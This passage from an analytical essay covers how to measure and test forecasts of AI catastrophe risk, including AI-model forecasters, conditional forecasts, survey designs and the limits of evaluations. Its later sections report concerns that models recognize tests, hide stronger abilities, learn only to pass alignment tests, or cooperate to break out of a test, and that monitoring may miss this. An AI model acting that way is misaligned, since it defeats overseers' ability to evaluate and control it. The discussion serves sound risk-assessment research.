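The experts gave their estimates before the summer's break-ins became public, and the models gave theirs, which were higher, afterward. The break-ins may not explain the difference, because the models could have given higher estimates all along and AIRO had no earlier reading for comparison. Later changes can be measured against the launch figures.

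AIRO also collects conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the highest score on the capabilities index six months later, then gives two risk estimates, one for if the actual score is above its median prediction and one for if it is below. Those two outcomes are equally likely under the model's forecast, so the two estimates should average to its overall risk estimate. For example, if a model's overall estimate is 0.47% and its estimate for a high score is 0.60%, its estimate for a low score should be 0.34%.

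At launch, the median prediction for the index on March 10, 2027, was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a 25% chance of being exceeded, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, enough to raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. In March 2027, anyone could compare the actual score with each model's predictions and check whether its risk forecast had changed as its earlier conditional forecast implied.

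But some of the four models may no longer be on the dashboard by then. AIRO replaces an older model when a newer one scores higher, which can change the median even if no model has changed its forecast. At launch, the forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. If the middle two were 5.5% and 6.5%, for example, replacing GPT-6 Astra with a new model that agreed with Opus 5 would lower the median to 3.5%. A reader who saw only the median might attribute the drop to reassuring news from that week.

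To avoid this, the institute could keep each outgoing model running for a few months and report its forecasts separately. Changes in the outgoing models' forecasts would show the effect of news, and the gap between their forecasts and those of their replacements would show the effect of switching models. Statisticians do something similar when they replace a product in a price index.

If one widely shared news article shifts all four models' forecasts, their agreement is also little more informative than a single forecast. All four launch models came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and may share tendencies from training. A model that searches for catastrophe forecasts may also find LEAP's results, or AIRO's own, and move its forecast toward them. But the four models' 2050 forecasts differed fivefold, which shows that they weren't simply copying one source.

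AI forecasters allow an experiment that is impossible with people. A researcher could give two copies of a model the same collection of news, add an account of a chatbot scandal to only one, and repeat this many times to measure how much the scandal moved the forecast. She could then do the same with a virology result and compare the two effects. The copies would be identical apart from what they had read, so party, age and memory of earlier events could not explain a difference between their forecasts.

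By July 2026 an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. That benchmark can score only questions whose answers are already known, so it doesn't show that models are accurate about the year 2050. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which summarizes a workshop, calls checking such estimates against reality a key unresolved challenge. Some studies have found that AI models give risk estimates close to those of human experts, but this is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because groups of human experts disagree with one another.

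Another approach is to decide in advance how risk depends on test scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a disaster into steps and links each step to a benchmark. Human experts, and AI models playing experts, then estimate how much easier each step becomes at different levels of performance. A new model's scores then produce a new risk estimate without another survey. News of a chatbot insulting its users couldn't affect this estimate, but the estimate also misses any danger the benchmarks don't measure, such as agents cooperating to break out of a test.

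### A short set of questions for the public

Most people can't spend an hour on conditional forecasts, but a pollster could ask them four questions every three months. The wording of each question would stay the same, and its answer scale would include small probabilities such as 1 in 1,000.

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Competence | If people asked a leading chatbot 100 everyday questions, how many would it answer badly? |
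| Misuse | How likely is it that by the end of 2035, people using AI cause a disaster that kills at least 100,000 people? |
| Loss of control | How likely is it that by the end of 2035, an AI system that its developers can't control causes a disaster that kills at least 100,000 people? |
| Harmless gaffe | How likely is it that in the next 12 months, a leading AI company apologizes for something foolish or offensive its chatbot said? |

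The gaffe question is a control. A scandal like Grok's should raise people's answers to it, and may raise their answers to the competence question, but gives them little reason to change their answers about disasters. A new test result showing dangerous capabilities should raise the disaster answers and barely change the gaffe answers. If the gaffe answers also rise after a virology result, people may be choosing higher numbers for every question.

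Each survey could also include a small version of the random-exposure experiment. Before the questions, a random half of the sample would read two or three sentences about a real evaluation. A separately drawn random half would read about a gaffe, so some people would read both, some one and some neither. The questions would stay the same in every survey, but the evaluation findings would change and should include reassuring ones.

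| What respondents read | Change if evidence drives concern | Change if embarrassment drives concern |
|---|---|---|
| A model outscored most expert virologists | Misuse rises | Little change |
| A model kept attacking despite signs that its targets were real | Loss of control rises most | Rises only as much as after a gaffe |
| AI did not help novices in a laboratory trial | Misuse falls | No fall |
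| A chatbot praised Hitler | Gaffe and perhaps competence rise | Misuse and loss of control rise as well |

Asking two disaster questions also tests whether people are responding to the evidence, because a finding should mainly change their answer about the risk it concerns. If every alarming evaluation raised both answers by about the same amount, people would be reacting to bad news about AI without distinguishing between risks.

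With 4,000 respondents, the pollster could detect an effect of about 3 points from reading a finding, before weighting. If she compared people who read only the finding with people who read only the gaffe, each group would have about 1,000 people, so she could detect only a difference of more than 4 points. To detect smaller effects, she could combine several surveys that used similar findings.

Before a scheduled result, such as a repeat of the Active Site trial, a pollster could also ask a separate sample whether each possible outcome would raise or lower their estimate of the risk of misuse. Those who say a bad result would raise it and a good one would lower it have committed themselves to respond to the evidence, and she could survey them again after the result to see whether they did. The main sample shouldn't get this question, because it would reveal what the pollster was looking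 for.

### How these measures fail

A test stops being useful when the best models pass nearly all of it. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, but could not use the results to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR relied partly on other evidence to judge that the model was roughly on trend and probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity writer's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated.

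A survey that asked what people would conclude when a model passed one of these tests could have recorded their response only once, even if models later became ten times as capable. Asking about several levels of success avoids this. In the novice trial, 5% of the AI group succeeded, which leaves plenty of room for higher success rates, and forecasters have already said what they would conclude from 25% or 50%.

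High scores can mislead in other ways. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and may have stronger hidden abilities. A person asked how she would respond to a reassuring test result should therefore know how the testers checked for these problems.

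A conditional forecast can also fail because its trigger is vague. This can happen when the trigger is a model crossing a company's threshold, even though companies often say whether one has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's report had also changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Someone who had promised in the spring to double her risk estimate when a model crossed one of these thresholds would not have known in the autumn whether to do so.

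Ratings in words are no better, because readers can interpret them differently. The commentary on Anthropic's report notes that the report's rating of misalignment risk went from "very low" to "low." One reader might take that as a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and another as a rise from 1% to 5%, with no way to tell from the rating that they disagreed.

However, a precise trigger can miss the event that matters. LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it did not count because the models had already been released. The rule prevented an argument over the answer, but a survey about how government action affects risk estimates would also have needed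 a question about orders made after release.

Unpublished evidence is the hardest problem to fix. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July. But they thought this was mainly due to the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or training, and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

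That doubt makes a low rating much less informative. Suppose the company would have rated the risk as low in 95% of worlds where it was low and in 80% of those where it was high. An observer who started with a 5% chance that it was high should lower her estimate only to 4.2%. The reviewers' reason for agreeing also implies that, if limited ability kept the risk low, a much more capable model should raise the estimate unless safeguards or training have improved enough to replace that protection.

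Some examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders who read only the public version would have had good reason to be more reassured than METR was. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions, but a harsher review might not have appeared.

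METR had better disclosure terms for its November assessment of research at Anthropic. It could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, since publishing the evidence might increase the danger METR was trying to measure.

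An outside evaluator could make such evidence more useful by estimating the risk before and after seeing the confidential material. It could publish both numbers with a general description of the reasons for any change. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's judgment, but they would know how much the confidential material had changed its estimate, and in which direction.
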